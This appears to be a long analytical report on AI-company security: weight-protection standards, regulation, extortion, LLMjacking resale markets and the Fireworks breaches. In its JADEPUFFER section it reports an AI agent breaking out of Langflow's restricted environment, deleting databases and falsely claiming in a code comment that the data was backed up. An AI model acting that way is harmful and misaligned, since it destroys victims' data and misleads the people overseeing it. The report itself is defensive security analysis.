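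Stelling and colleagues also scored how clearly each company stated what its security had to achieve. Google DeepMind and Meta each received 75%, while OpenAI received 10% because it did not state how much security would be enough. A company can score well on stating its security goals and badly on its measures for meeting them, as Meta did, or the reverse.

These scores measure companies' promises, and Stelling and colleagues cautioned that actual practice may differ. A company with excellent security but a short policy would score badly. The scores also predate all five 2026 frameworks. xAI, for instance, has since specified the standards it follows.

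The most recent broad assessment is *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute found that the new frameworks were fuller but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, "genuinely independent audits" and clear decision-making authority. It credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits.

None of these assessors tested a company's defences. Their findings make it plausible that some developers have adopted much of SL3 since 2024, but don't establish that any has adopted all of it. When Anthropic introduced its standard in May 2025, it wrote that the initial implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

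### Who counts as an insider

Whether Anthropic meets its own security standard can depend on one definition. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, a longtime participant in debates about AI safety, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Anthropic had listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers its standard should stop. But it ran its models in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Habryka argued that an espionage team at one of these companies could steal the models' weights.

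Habryka reasoned that, with a senior executive's backing, such a team could alter the access logs or redirect traffic meant for a new server, and so gain physical control of a machine running the model. It could then read the unencrypted weights from memory. He cited a paper by Anthropic on how data centres could resist this kind of attack, and noted that most of the paper's recommendations were not yet standard practice. He thought a theft unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. But he objected that Anthropic had promised protection it couldn't provide.

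Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections without exception everywhere it deployed its models, including the cloud. He declined to discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant a cloud provider could not extract the weights even with high-level support. Clinton referred him to the policy change of 14 May 2025, which excluded sophisticated insiders.

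Before that change, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's public log of revisions. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and every insider working for a state, so the standard still covered only insiders who had no access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic made the change eight days before it first applied the standard to a released model.

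Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, argued that the exclusion put Habryka's scenario outside the policy's scope. He took "insiders" to include people at partner companies with authorised access, and cited a definition from the American government's cybersecurity agency that seemed to support him. Habryka answered that everyone he had consulted took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broader definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the company's promise, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights.

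Karnofsky had been thinking of people with permission to access the weights, but the footnote refers to people with access to the systems that process them. He said he did not know why Anthropic had worded it that way. The two groups can be very different, because a data centre technician may be able to reach a machine without permission to use the weights stored on it.

Habryka has the better argument about the wording. The policy listed "internal employees" separately from outside attackers, and few readers would guess that the term "insider" covered an executive at Amazon. That does not prove Anthropic broke its promise, since nobody established that such a team would succeed. One reply to Habryka described the Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that its staff cannot log in to customers' machines. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the system and found no gaps in Amazon's claim.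 Habryka responded that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have often defeated protections of this kind. Someone who can tamper with the hardware may not need to log in, so blocking logins doesn't resolve that objection.

A criminal gang is unlikely to have an Amazon executive on its side, but the exclusion affects criminals too. Another participant objected that gangs commonly break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. If the exclusion covered such cases, little would remain of the promise to stop organised crime. The policy covered criminal groups, so the promise presumably applied to attacks using a researcher's stolen login, but not to attacks helped by a bribed researcher. The company might have trouble telling the two apart with its monitoring software.

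Karnofsky also explained that he thought the standard was for containing the threat from terrorists acting alone or in small groups, his main concern about models at that level. He believed that security which kept out most opportunistic attackers would be enough. That level of security is close to RAND's definition of SL2. His reasoning resembles Google DeepMind's argument about weapons, and both are weaker if terrorists can buy what a gang has stolen.

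He said he would push for a clearer policy next time. Anthropic has since issued versions 3.0 to 3.3, and its published summaries of the changes do not mention insiders. Version 3.2, from April 2026, does allow more outside scrutiny by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, request external reviews of the company's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

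### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Signatories must define a Security Goal that identifies the attackers they intend to stop, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. xAI's framework takes the term "Security Goal" from this code, and OpenAI's list of measures closely follows the code's headings. The code's measures against insiders include background checks for people who might get access to unreleased weights.

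The code does not make SL3 the minimum, though some people had expected it to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote an example policy for developers, the *Safety and Security Framework*, which called for measures "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals". In a later edition (2025), METR noted that it had based an older version on the third draft of the code. Under the final code, each company defines its own security goal and gives its framework to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator may know things about a company's security that the public does not. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, although the Act's general duty still applies to it.

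California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The law covers both employees and gangs, but it sets no minimum level of protection against either. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty may discourage precise promises, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

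The California law also does little to reveal thefts. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the theft of weights qualifies by itself only if it results in death or injury. If a gang copied a model and quietly sold it, the developer might have no duty to report the theft under that provision. The EU code is stricter and requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including the theft of weights.

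### How a company could prove its security

Companies have a good reason to withhold details, because a map of the systems that hold weights, or a list of known weaknesses, would save a gang months of work. But secrecy can also hide poor security, and outsiders can't tell whether it does. After his exchange with Clinton, Habryka received brief private comments that he could not share, so other readers could not judge them.

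Standard audits fill only part of the gap. OpenAI and xAI rely on SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor checks over several months whether a company's controls work as described. OpenAI is also certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. These audits can expose a company that neglects its own rules, but they don't test whether the rules would stop ten experienced hackers with $1 million, because neither standard defines the attacker a company has to withstand.

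*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 policy, says that transparent outside audits would be more convincing, or at least the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. It also suggests short statements about which attacks skilled testers had tried without success, a record of past security incidents, and a list of the attackers that the company does and does not expect to stop. Much of this would reveal little that criminals could use, since a gang learns almost nothing useful from hearing that a certain team spent four months trying to reach the weights and failed.

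Someone also has to carry out the checks and act on the results. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and used them to develop four options for AI.

| Option | How it checks companies | Expected security | Burden on industry |
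|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Audits, inspections in person, government penetration tests, incident reports, protected whistleblowers | High | High |
| Approval for sales to the federal government | Third-party audits, regular scans for vulnerabilities, incident reports | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Third-party audits, regular scans, incident reports, a public register | Medium to low | Low |
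| Self-regulation with government help | No common checks, but wider access to government penetration tests for companies that want them | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements. The two middle options are voluntary, and Mitch and colleagues expect this to weaken the rules, since strict requirements would deter companies from joining. Self-regulation could include government penetration tests, but only for companies that chose them. Only the first option would let government testers and inspectors examine a company whether or not it agreed.

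The most direct way to prove that a company has reached SL3 would be to stage a realistic attack. RAND already includes white-box red-teaming in SL3, and its definition of OC3 specifies the team's size, time and budget. A separate test would give one person an ordinary researcher's access and measure how much of the weights that person could remove. Both tests would have to include the cloud providers' data centres, or they would miss the weakness Habryka described. The testers could give the full results to a regulator and publish only the scope and the outcome.

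Even then, a failed attack proves less than a successful one. A single successful theft would be strong evidence that the company had not reached SL3, and would show it what to repair. But if a gang's real chance of stealing the weights were 5% per attempt, a single test would miss the problem 95% of the time. To be 95% confident that the chance was below 5%, a company would need 59 independent tests without a theft, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At OC3's full budget of $1 million per test, that would cost $59 million, and the company's systems would change long before the last test ended. Inspectors would also need to examine the design, especially whether the two security layers really are independent.

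## The view that extortion, not weight theft, is the main criminal threat

Some critics of SL3 think the standard has the wrong priorities because it protects model weights, which criminals seldom try to sell, but leaves exposed the material they routinely use, such as customer data, internal documents and secrets.

The known incidents fit this view. Gangs have taken customer data and secrets from AI companies and offered source code for sale, but there is no publicly confirmed case of criminals stealing a leading model's weights. The lack of known thefts is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a victim may never notice that someone copied its weights, may have no duty to report the theft, and has little reason to disclose it voluntarily. A gang that sold the weights privately would also keep the theft secret.

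Stolen weights are also hard to sell. The buyer needs suitable hardware and engineers, has to trust a criminal's description of the file, and gets a product that loses value whenever a better model comes out. A business that openly sold access to a stolen model would risk prosecution if anyone recognised the model. An extortionist avoids these problems by selling to the victim, who already knows what the data is worth.

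Those who defend the focus on weights reply that the amount of harm matters as well as the number of attacks. If extortion were 100 times as likely as weight theft in a given year, but a theft did 1,000 times as much damage, the expected damage from theft would be ten times as great. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones, but the example shows why counting incidents can't settle the argument. A company can replace a stolen password and rebuild a locked server, but it can't recall a stolen model, which other people may copy and run without the developer's safeguards.

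The two kinds of attack also hurt different people. An extorted company bears much of the loss itself, so it has a reason to defend itself even if no standard requires it to. If a stolen model helped someone build a weapon, most of the victims would be strangers, and the developer might spend too little on preventing that. This argument is less convincing when extortionists steal customer data, because customers also suffer when a company is careless with their records.

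A gang could combine the two threats by stealing weights and demanding money not to publish them. It would then not need to find a buyer with a data centre. As more gangs make their money from data extortion, weights may become more attractive to them.

The critics have a stronger case when they say that protecting the weights does little to protect a company's other data. SL3's output caps work because a useful copy of a model is huge and most research results are small. But a gang can blackmail a company with a handful of documents, and no company can limit its email and customer databases to 10 GB of outgoing data a year. The harm that stolen weights could cause justifies the strictest controls for them, but a company that protects only its weights remains vulnerable to extortion, which is the more likely attack.

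### From locked files to stolen data

Many ransomware gangs both lock a victim's files and steal them. This is known as double extortion, and it lets the gang threaten to leak the files even if the victim can restore its systems without the gang's help. Some gangs now steal files without locking them.

*Out of the Crypt*, an analysis by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documents a shift away from encryption in extortion. Attackers used encryption in 78% of the extortion cases Unit 42 observed in 2025, down from about 90% or more in 2021 through 2024, so the share without encryption at least roughly doubled. Unit 42 also cites Google, Mandiant's owner, which saw data theft and extortion grow from about 2% of incidents in 2020 to 15% in 2025. Resilience, a cyber-insurance company, saw extortion without encryption rise from 49% of incidents in the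 first half of 2025 to 65% in the second.

These percentages differ so much partly because each firm has different customers and counts differently. They all point the same way, but they don't show that encryption is dying out. It still featured in nearly four out of five of Unit 42's cases, so a company that prepares only for leaks is taking a considerable risk.

Besides better backups, Unit 42 gives three reasons for the change. Security software on victims' computers more often interrupts an attack before it finishes, gangs can copy data out faster, and companies may now fear lawsuits, fines and lost reputation more than a few days of downtime.

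Gangs also use legal deadlines to rush victims into negotiating before they know what was stolen. European privacy law gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, and American securities rules give them four days to disclose. Britain's NCSC and NCA note that a company can pay the gang and still be fined, which is hard to reconcile with Unit 42's argument that the penalties compel companies to pay. Paying might prevent a leak that would have led to lawsuits, but the company must still report the theft.

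A gang usually makes the threat public by listing the victim on its leak site, often with a few sample files and a countdown to publication, which it can extend if negotiations are going well. Journalists may then call the company for comment, which adds to the pressure on its executives. According to Krebs on Security, gangs also contact reporters and board members themselves, and victims of the alliance around ShinyHunters often first learn of a breach when their name appears in one of its Telegram chats.

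The English-speaking crews go further, flooding inboxes with email and threatening executives with violence. Allison Nixon, the researcher who follows the alliance, compares its methods with sextortion, in which a blackmailer keeps the target constantly engaged and afraid of the consequences of refusing. Unit 42 reports that another group, BlackFile, swats employees. ShinyHunters also knocks victims' websites offline and leaks information to the media.

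Gangs that encrypt files look first for the accounts that manage backups, then delete or lock whatever those accounts can reach. A backup that shares a network and an administrator's login with the original files may therefore be lost along with them.

Criminals who break into a company no longer need their own leak site or ransomware. Unit 42 reports that TeamPCP, a group that hides malicious code in other people's software, worked with the operators of LAPSUS$ to extort victims through the LAPSUS$ leak site, and also worked with a ransomware service called Vect. Such partnerships let intruders make money from AI companies whose data they wouldn't know how to sell.

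### Ransomware designed for AI models

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described an extortionist, which it named JADEPUFFER, that used an AI agent to attack AI systems. According to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, a person had still chosen the victim, set up the servers and found the initial credentials.

In the first attack, described in *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the agent got in through a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. The flaw lets outsiders run code on servers without the latest updates. From there the agent attacked a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, then deleted entire databases and left a demand for Bitcoin.

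Paying would not have brought the records back, because the agent displayed the random encryption key once and never saved it or sent it anywhere. The payment address was also doubtful. It appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, so the agent may have reproduced it from its training data, although it also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. The agent wrote in a code comment that the deleted data was "already backed up" to another server, but Clark found no evidence of this.

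JADEPUFFER returned to the same Langflow server with new ransomware, called ENCFORGE, after Sysdig published its findings (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER evolves*). ENCFORGE looks for about 180 types of file, including the main formats for model weights, training data and the indexes that AI applications use to search documents. Its instructions suggest other AI formats that a user might add, so its focus on models seems deliberate.

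ENCFORGE is more professional than the tools in the first attack. It locks the encryption key with a public key built into the program, and only the matching private key can unlock it. If the operator has kept that private key, a paying victim could in principle recover the files. ENCFORGE also closes programs that are using the files, and it contains Windows commands for deleting the operating system's recovery copies. The ransom note says the operator will delete the key unless the victim makes contact within seven days.

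The program can't send data over a network, and Clark saw no sign of data theft or a leak site. An egress limit would therefore not stop it. Controls over who can change files on the machines that hold weights are more useful. SL3's ban on running less secure applications on those machines would also keep a tool like Langflow away from the weights.

Clark estimates that rebuilding one specialised AI model for business use would cost $75,000 to $500,000 in computing and engineers' time. The estimate covers several training runs because the first rarely produces a usable model. Companies often keep several models on the same storage, and ENCFORGE could lock all of them. If the training data is stored there too, the company has to reconstruct it before retraining.

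These are estimates of possible losses, and Clark identifies no organisation that lost a model. The agent tried to download ENCFORGE to the server but failed. It then wrote and corrected a series of scripts, in under five and a half minutes, to break out of Langflow's restricted environment and start the ransomware on the underlying machine. The final script was supposed to copy ENCFORGE from the folder where the download had failed. Clark doesn't explain how the file could have got there, and gives no count of locked files. Sysdig's researchers obtained their own copy of ENCFORGE from the attacker's server.

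The Langflow server may even have been a decoy. Clark's first article mentions planted text that the agent read and a "jail" where it saved a stolen file. Both suggest a trap, although Clark doesn't call it one. So there is good evidence that someone built ransomware for AI models and tried to use it, but much weaker evidence that the attack destroyed any models.

A leading developer would also be a harder target than the estimate assumes. The Langflow flaw had been on the US government's list of actively exploited vulnerabilities since May 2025, more than a year before the attack, so a company that meets SL3's deadlines for updates should have patched it by then. But such a developer could also lose far more. RAND quotes $78 million for training GPT-4, more than 150 times Clark's highest figure, and a company that lost its only copy of such a model would have to spend much of that again.

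### Nvidia and the problem of judging a gang's claim

Gangs have a motive to exaggerate what they stole and companies have a motive to play it down, so it can be hard to tell who is right. Three claims against the chip designer Nvidia in 2026 and one from 2022 illustrate the problem.

On 18 November 2026, the ransomware group The Gentlemen listed Nvidia on its leak site with a countdown of about ten days. The entry contained no evidence of a break-in, according to *Nvidia ransom demand* (Naprys, 2026). The group still could not be ignored, because it was one of the most active ransomware services. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke The Gentlemen* counted about 332 victims on the group's leak site in the first five months of the year.

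Nvidia said it was investigating a possible incident at an outside partner and had no indication that anyone had compromised its own systems. HardverFokusz.hu's *Zsarolók célkeresztjébe került az Nvidia* (2026) pointed to a possible explanation. Since 6 October, The Gentlemen had also listed Jentech Precision Industrial, a Taiwanese company in Nvidia's network of hardware partners, and claimed to have taken more than 9 TB from it. If some of those files concerned Nvidia's products, the gang could have used them to threaten Nvidia without entering its network.

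This remains a guess. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Nvidia confirms it is investigating possible third-party data breach* that on 23 November, five days before the deadline, Nvidia was still saying it would "continue to monitor the situation". The deadline has passed, and no one has confirmed that the gang held anything from Nvidia's own systems.

INC Ransom, another ransomware group, made a more detailed claim on 3 December, saying it had about 650 GB of Nvidia's files and would publish them in 21 days, on 24 December. *NVIDIA Hit with a massive 650GB data theft claim by INC Ransom* (Naprys, 2026) reports that the alleged files include engineering documents and executives' contact details. *Ransomware Group Claims It Stole 650 GB of Nvidia Data* (Faisal, 2026) adds that they supposedly cover projects from 2019 to 2026 and include design files, component lists, low-level software and plans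 for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's current platform for training large AI models.

INC Ransom also posted 25 images as samples. According to EconoTimes' *INC Ransom Claims 650 GB of Files Came From Nvidia* (2026), nobody had independently confirmed where the files came from or whether they were genuine, and Nvidia had not confirmed a breach. A supplier is again a plausible source, because a company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips would need component lists, design files and low-level software. The Russian news site SecurityLab attached the name of one such manufacturer, Ingrasys, to its report, *NVIDIA дали 3 недели на размышления* (Antipov, 2026). This suggests where to look but does not prove that the files came from Ingrasys.

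Nvidia's earlier cases give reasons for both belief and doubt. In 2022, the company confirmed that an attacker had broken into its systems and leaked employees' credentials and some proprietary information, according to Reuters' *Nvidia says employee, company information leaked online after cyber attack* (2022). HardverFokusz.hu attributes the attack to LAPSUS$.

In May 2026, by contrast, ShinyHunters offered "millions of real user records" from Nvidia's game-streaming service, GeForce Now, and said it had taken the whole database. Nvidia found the problem was limited to a partner in Armenia, according to PC Gamer's *The same group that tried to ransom Rockstar over GTA 6*. The security consultancy S-RM (2026) reported that the breach had still exposed customers' email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth, and had gone undetected for nearly two months.

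Readers can weigh a new claim by asking whether each piece of evidence could exist if the claim were false. A logo and a countdown could, since anyone can put them on a website. *Ransomware Data Leak Sites Report* (2025), from H-ISAC, a group that shares security information among health organisations, warns that gangs make mistakes on these sites and misname victims. It also advises readers to check whether a listed company is one of their suppliers.

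Sample files are better evidence, but they show only that the gang has some documents, which may have come from a partner or an older breach. Dates can help identify the source. If INC Ransom really has files from 2026, its files can't all be left over from the 2022 theft. Investigators can also look for documents that only one company would have held, or compare the samples with records of who downloaded which files.

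The company's statement needs equally careful reading, because "No impact to Nvidia-operated services" was compatible with the loss of Nvidia customers' data in Armenia. Whose server the thief entered matters little to customers, but it matters a great deal to the company deciding whether to pay, because a gang that never got into the company's network can't threaten to lock it.

### Limiting the damage

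No single precaution works against every form of extortion. The table compares the main threats with SL3's controls on weights and omits the measures for the wider network.

| Threat | What the gang needs | Help from SL3's controls on weights | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking business systems | Control of administrators' accounts | Little, since these systems hold no weights | Offline backups and practice in restoring them |
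| Locking models and training data | Permission to change stored files | Some: access rules help, output caps don't | Offline or unalterable copies |
| Publishing customer data or documents | A few sensitive files | Little | Keeping less data, spotting transfers early |
| Publishing weights | A copy of a very large file | Strong | Output caps, approvals and monitoring |
| Threatening staff and their families | Names, phone numbers and addresses | None | A plan shared with the people responsible for physical security |

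Clark recommends keeping snapshots of working models either offline or in a form that nobody can alter. For the second option, a storage system can block anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting a copy until a set date. An intruder with a stolen login then has to break the storage system's protections to tamper with the copy.

AI developers already save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's state during training, so that a hardware failure doesn't force them to start again. Checkpoints don't help against ransomware if the intruder can reach the storage they are on, so the company needs some copies elsewhere. How often it makes these copies determines how much work it can lose. If a training run costs $78 million and lasts 100 days, each day costs $780,000. The company could then lose up to about $5.5 million of work with weekly backups, or up to $780,000 with daily ones.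 The backups also have to include the training data and code, because a checkpoint is of limited use without them.

Backing up weights conflicts with the SL3 goal of keeping few copies, because each backup is another file that a gang could steal. A company can reconcile the two by treating the backup as one of its few approved storage locations, encrypting it, and keeping the key elsewhere under the control of several people. It must also ensure that ransomware can't lock the only copy of that key.

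Restoring a large system is slow, and an untested backup may be incomplete. Rehearsing a recovery shows how long it takes and which system has to come back first. It also lets a company decide in advance who may disconnect a data centre, who speaks to customers and who calls the police. Unit 42 warns that swatting causes confusion when the cybersecurity and physical security teams aren't in regular contact. A company can warn the police that an executive's address may attract false emergency calls.

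Early detection helps most when an intruder needs time to find the valuable files. Unit 42 advises companies to learn their normal outgoing traffic, set alarms for unusual amounts or speeds, and watch for "staging", when an intruder gathers files in one place before sending them out. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, which leaves time for these measures to work. But in one Unit 42 case, the thief went from entry to removing data in 39 seconds, too quickly for a person to act on an alert. Clark also suggests an alarm that sounds when encrypted files appear in folders that hold models. Encryption would already have begun by then, but the company could still save the remaining files.

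Some data will probably get out, so it helps to store less of it. A game-streaming partner that never stored birth dates couldn't have lost them. AI companies can delete old customer datasets and conversation logs, and remove finished projects from everyday storage. But security teams use old logs to reconstruct intrusions and to find customers who misuse a model, so the company can keep those logs for a fixed period on a separate system that an ordinary employee's stolen login can't access.

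### Whether to pay

The case for paying is strongest when a gang has locked something the victim can't rebuild. Established ransomware services have a reputation to protect, which gives them a reason to unlock the files after payment, and a company losing money every hour may find that the ransom costs less than the delay. Before paying, a victim can also ask the gang to unlock a few files to prove that it can. The gang would have failed this test in the first JADEPUFFER attack, because nobody had kept the key.

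Paying to stop a leak is a different bargain, because the company gets only a promise. The most it should pay is (*r* − *s*) × *L*, where *r* is the chance of publication if it refuses, *s* is the chance if it pays, and *L* is the extra loss that publication would cause. Unit 42 puts the average cost of data-theft extortion at $5.08 million, but that is too high a value for *L* because it includes the cost of investigating the break-in and informing customers, which the company has to do anyway.

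Suppose publication would add $2 million to a victim's losses, and paying would reduce its likelihood from 90% to 50%. The gang's promise not to publish is then worth at most $800,000. If the gang is just as likely to publish after being paid, the promise is worth nothing. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why a victim needs to find out how the gang treated earlier victims who paid.

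That is hard to learn. Leak sites mainly list companies that haven't paid, so The Gentlemen's 332 entries are little evidence of how many others settled quietly. Gangs also change their names and alliances. In May 2026, BlackFile closed its leak site and opened a new one as "Redact", according to Unit 42, and ShinyHunters distanced itself from the Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters alliance. A promise to delete data offers little assurance if the people who made it can drop the name and keep the files.

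Nixon thinks victims of that alliance should refuse to pay and say nothing more, and that long negotiations encourage the group to escalate. Krebs on Security reports that some victims have paid, perhaps as much to end the attacks on their executives as to protect the data. Nixon argues that companies should separate these two aims. The stolen data will never be as secret as it was, but Nixon assures victims that the harassment will end.

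Nixon's advice fits the way blackmailers usually behave, but there is little public evidence for it. One reader of Krebs's article objected that nobody had published proof that the group habitually breaks its agreements. The reader contrasted this with the 2024 police operation against the ransomware service LockBit, which the reader said had clearly shown that LockBit couldn't be trusted. Europol's information that harassment may continue after payment supports Nixon, but it comes from reports that Europol doesn't vouch for. An executive whose family is receiving threats may reasonably want stronger assurance that silence will end them.

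Paying may not end the company's other troubles either. S-RM reported in May 2026 that the online learning platform Canvas paid ShinyHunters and then faced an investigation by the American government. Paying a group under government sanctions may itself be illegal. Ransoms also finance further attacks, which mostly harm other companies, so a victim that considers only its own interests will pay more often than is good for everyone.

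A gang's promise to delete stolen weights would be worth even less than usual. Customer records lose some of their value to criminals as people change passwords and cancel cards, but a copied model works as well as it did on the day of the theft. The gang could take the ransom and still sell the file later.

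## Theft of access to AI models and computing power

A criminal can make money from an AI model by stealing a customer's access to it, without copying the model or bargaining with its owner. Companies that sell access usually charge by the token. A customer's programs log in with an API key, a secret that identifies the account to bill. Anyone who has the key can send prompts at the customer's expense. The thief doesn't need a data centre, and the key may also work for the provider's next model, whereas stolen weights go out of date.

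Unit 42's *Token Jacking* (August 2026) explains why the bills grow so quickly. Many providers don't limit how much an account can use, because a limit might interrupt the customer's work. They charge for usage at the end of a billing period, so a customer may not notice the theft until the thief has used an enormous amount.

SL3 does little to prevent this because it protects the weights on the developer's own systems, while the key may be on the laptop of a customer without such defences. The developer also has less to lose, since it can still charge the customer for the stolen usage. Unit 42 reports that victims have very little chance of recovering the money and that a theft could bankrupt a small business.

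### From one break-in to a resale market

The first report on the practice, Sysdig's *LLMjacking*, appeared in May 2024. It described intruders who exploited an old flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, and found cloud credentials on the server. They used the credentials to enter the victim's cloud account, where they tried to use Anthropic's Claude models. They targeted ten AI services in all. Sysdig calculated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day if nobody stopped it.

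Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the possible cost above $100,000 a day. The first thieves had used models already available in the victim's account, but others were now trying to switch on new ones. A company could therefore be billed for an expensive model it had never used. Some thieves wanted free access for themselves, while others sold it to people whom a provider had banned or to buyers in countries under sanctions.

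By 2026 criminals had divided the work much as ransomware gangs do. Some collect the secrets with password-stealing malware, phishing, or searches of poorly protected file shares and code repositories. Unit 42 also describes malicious software packages that copy a developer's keys and then infect whatever that developer releases next. According to Greig, Google's researchers found that some groups now concentrate on breaking in and pass the access to others, who resell it.

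The sellers often run what Unit 42 calls "transfer stations", websites that stand between the customer and the official AI service. Many advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. A customer buys credit anonymously and receives a login from the seller. The station forwards each prompt using one of its real keys, switches between keys and tracks what the customer owes. Much of this requires no special skill, because a large share of the stations run on a few free, open-source programs.

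Red Canary's *cloud service hijacking* explains that sellers also use several accounts so that losing one doesn't interrupt the service. A victim that cancels its key stops its own losses, but the seller's customers may notice nothing.

Techzine's *Google*, a news article on hackers' use of AI, reports that one big operation resold access at 40–60% below the retail price. At that discount, stolen usage worth $100,000 at retail would bring in $40,000 to $60,000. The article also says that the average price of an AI account doubled in 2026, which could mean that demand had grown or that better security had made accounts scarcer.

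Other sellers charge a flat fee. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes a service called Jet Night that offers unlimited use for about $60 a month and that Google believes runs on stolen keys. A low price alone doesn't prove theft, since a seller can also save money by sending prompts to a worse model than the one the customer paid for. Unit 42 warns of this substitution and says sellers may also search customers' conversations for information to use against those customers later.

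Many buyers are developers looking for a bargain. But Unit 42 points out that states could use the same services to obtain answers from leading models and cheaply train their own models on those answers. So a criminal who sells stolen access may help someone copy a model's abilities, even though the weights never leave the developer's servers.

### What Pillar Security's decoy recorded

Some companies run models on their own servers and leave them open to the internet without a login, so thieves can use the computing power without stealing a key. The security company Pillar Security set up a honeypot that imitated common mistakes of this kind. Cohen and Fogel (2026) report in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* that the honeypot recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026.

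Researchers traced part of this activity to a service called silver.inc. The process began with public search engines such as Shodan, which scan the internet and list the machines they can reach. A newly listed AI server attracted its first attempts within hours. On average, machines linked to silver.inc followed two to eight hours after the public scans. These machines tried the placeholder keys that developers often leave in test systems, listed the available models and checked the quality of the answers.

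silver.inc itself offered discounted access to more than 30 AI providers. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted both cryptocurrency and PayPal. Its administration page greeted visitors with the alias "Hecker", which Cohen and Fogel linked to an older service through shared technical settings. They call this a complete attribution, but an alias doesn't identify a person.

The study is good evidence that a reseller was looking for unprotected servers, but much weaker evidence of how common the thefts are. Each session was an attempt on a decoy, not a successful theft from a company, and silver.inc may not have sold access to every server it tested. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect AI models to files, databases and other software. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between the two campaigns, so the 35,000 sessions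 can't all count as attempts to resell models.

Cohen and Fogel's figures are also slightly inconsistent. They give an average of 972 attacks a day, but 35,000 sessions over 40 days would be 875 a day. The higher average would fit 36 days. The choice of decoy is a bigger problem. It attracted people looking for unlocked servers, so it can't show how often thieves get past a login. Pillar Security also sells protection for AI systems and has an interest in publicising the threat.

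### The size of the bills

Companies that called in investigators provide better evidence of the cost than Sysdig's 2024 estimate, because they faced actual charges. In November 2026, Google and Mandiant reported cases in which fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day. At some organisations, the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. The victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

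Unit 42 handled cases with similar losses, in which thieves connected an exposed secret to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the victim contained the theft. These are some of the worst cases, and neither company's figures show what share of businesses suffer such a theft. The amounts are also based on retail prices, so they overstate what the thieves earned.

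Sysdig has called LLMjacking "the new cryptomining", a reference to intruders who use other people's computers to produce cryptocurrency. The business model is similar, but illicit cryptomining consumes resources gradually, while LLMjacking can cause large spikes in charges within hours, according to Google researchers quoted by Greig. A company that checks its cloud spending once a month might notice a cryptocurrency miner in time to limit the damage, but could lose $3 million to a thief who spends $100,000 a day.

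### The two breaches at Fireworks

Fireworks runs AI models for other companies and helps them train their own. It has more than 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026. It is a tempting target for criminals in this market because it has computing power and holds both its own secrets and its customers' secrets.

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's security bulletin, the intruder had reached secrets that a small number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. When Fireworks published its first notice on 9 October, it had seen no sign that the intruder had obtained account or model data.

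The second breach began on 23 October, when intruders attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used the provider to reach the development machines and ran their own workload there, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected this the same day, and says it has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

The company revealed on 9 November that the intruders had also reached account details, invoices and payment histories. For a limited set of accounts, the October investigation found that the intrusion had also affected secrets, datasets and "incomplete models", which 杨 describes as unfinished model weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the second breach who said that it involved tens of thousands of files.

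This case shows that criminals looking for access to sell can also end up with model weights. The intruders' access to unfinished weights is some evidence against the view that criminals after quick money have no interest in models, although they may have copied the weights along with everything else. The weights came from customers' partly trained models, not from a leading developer's finished one.

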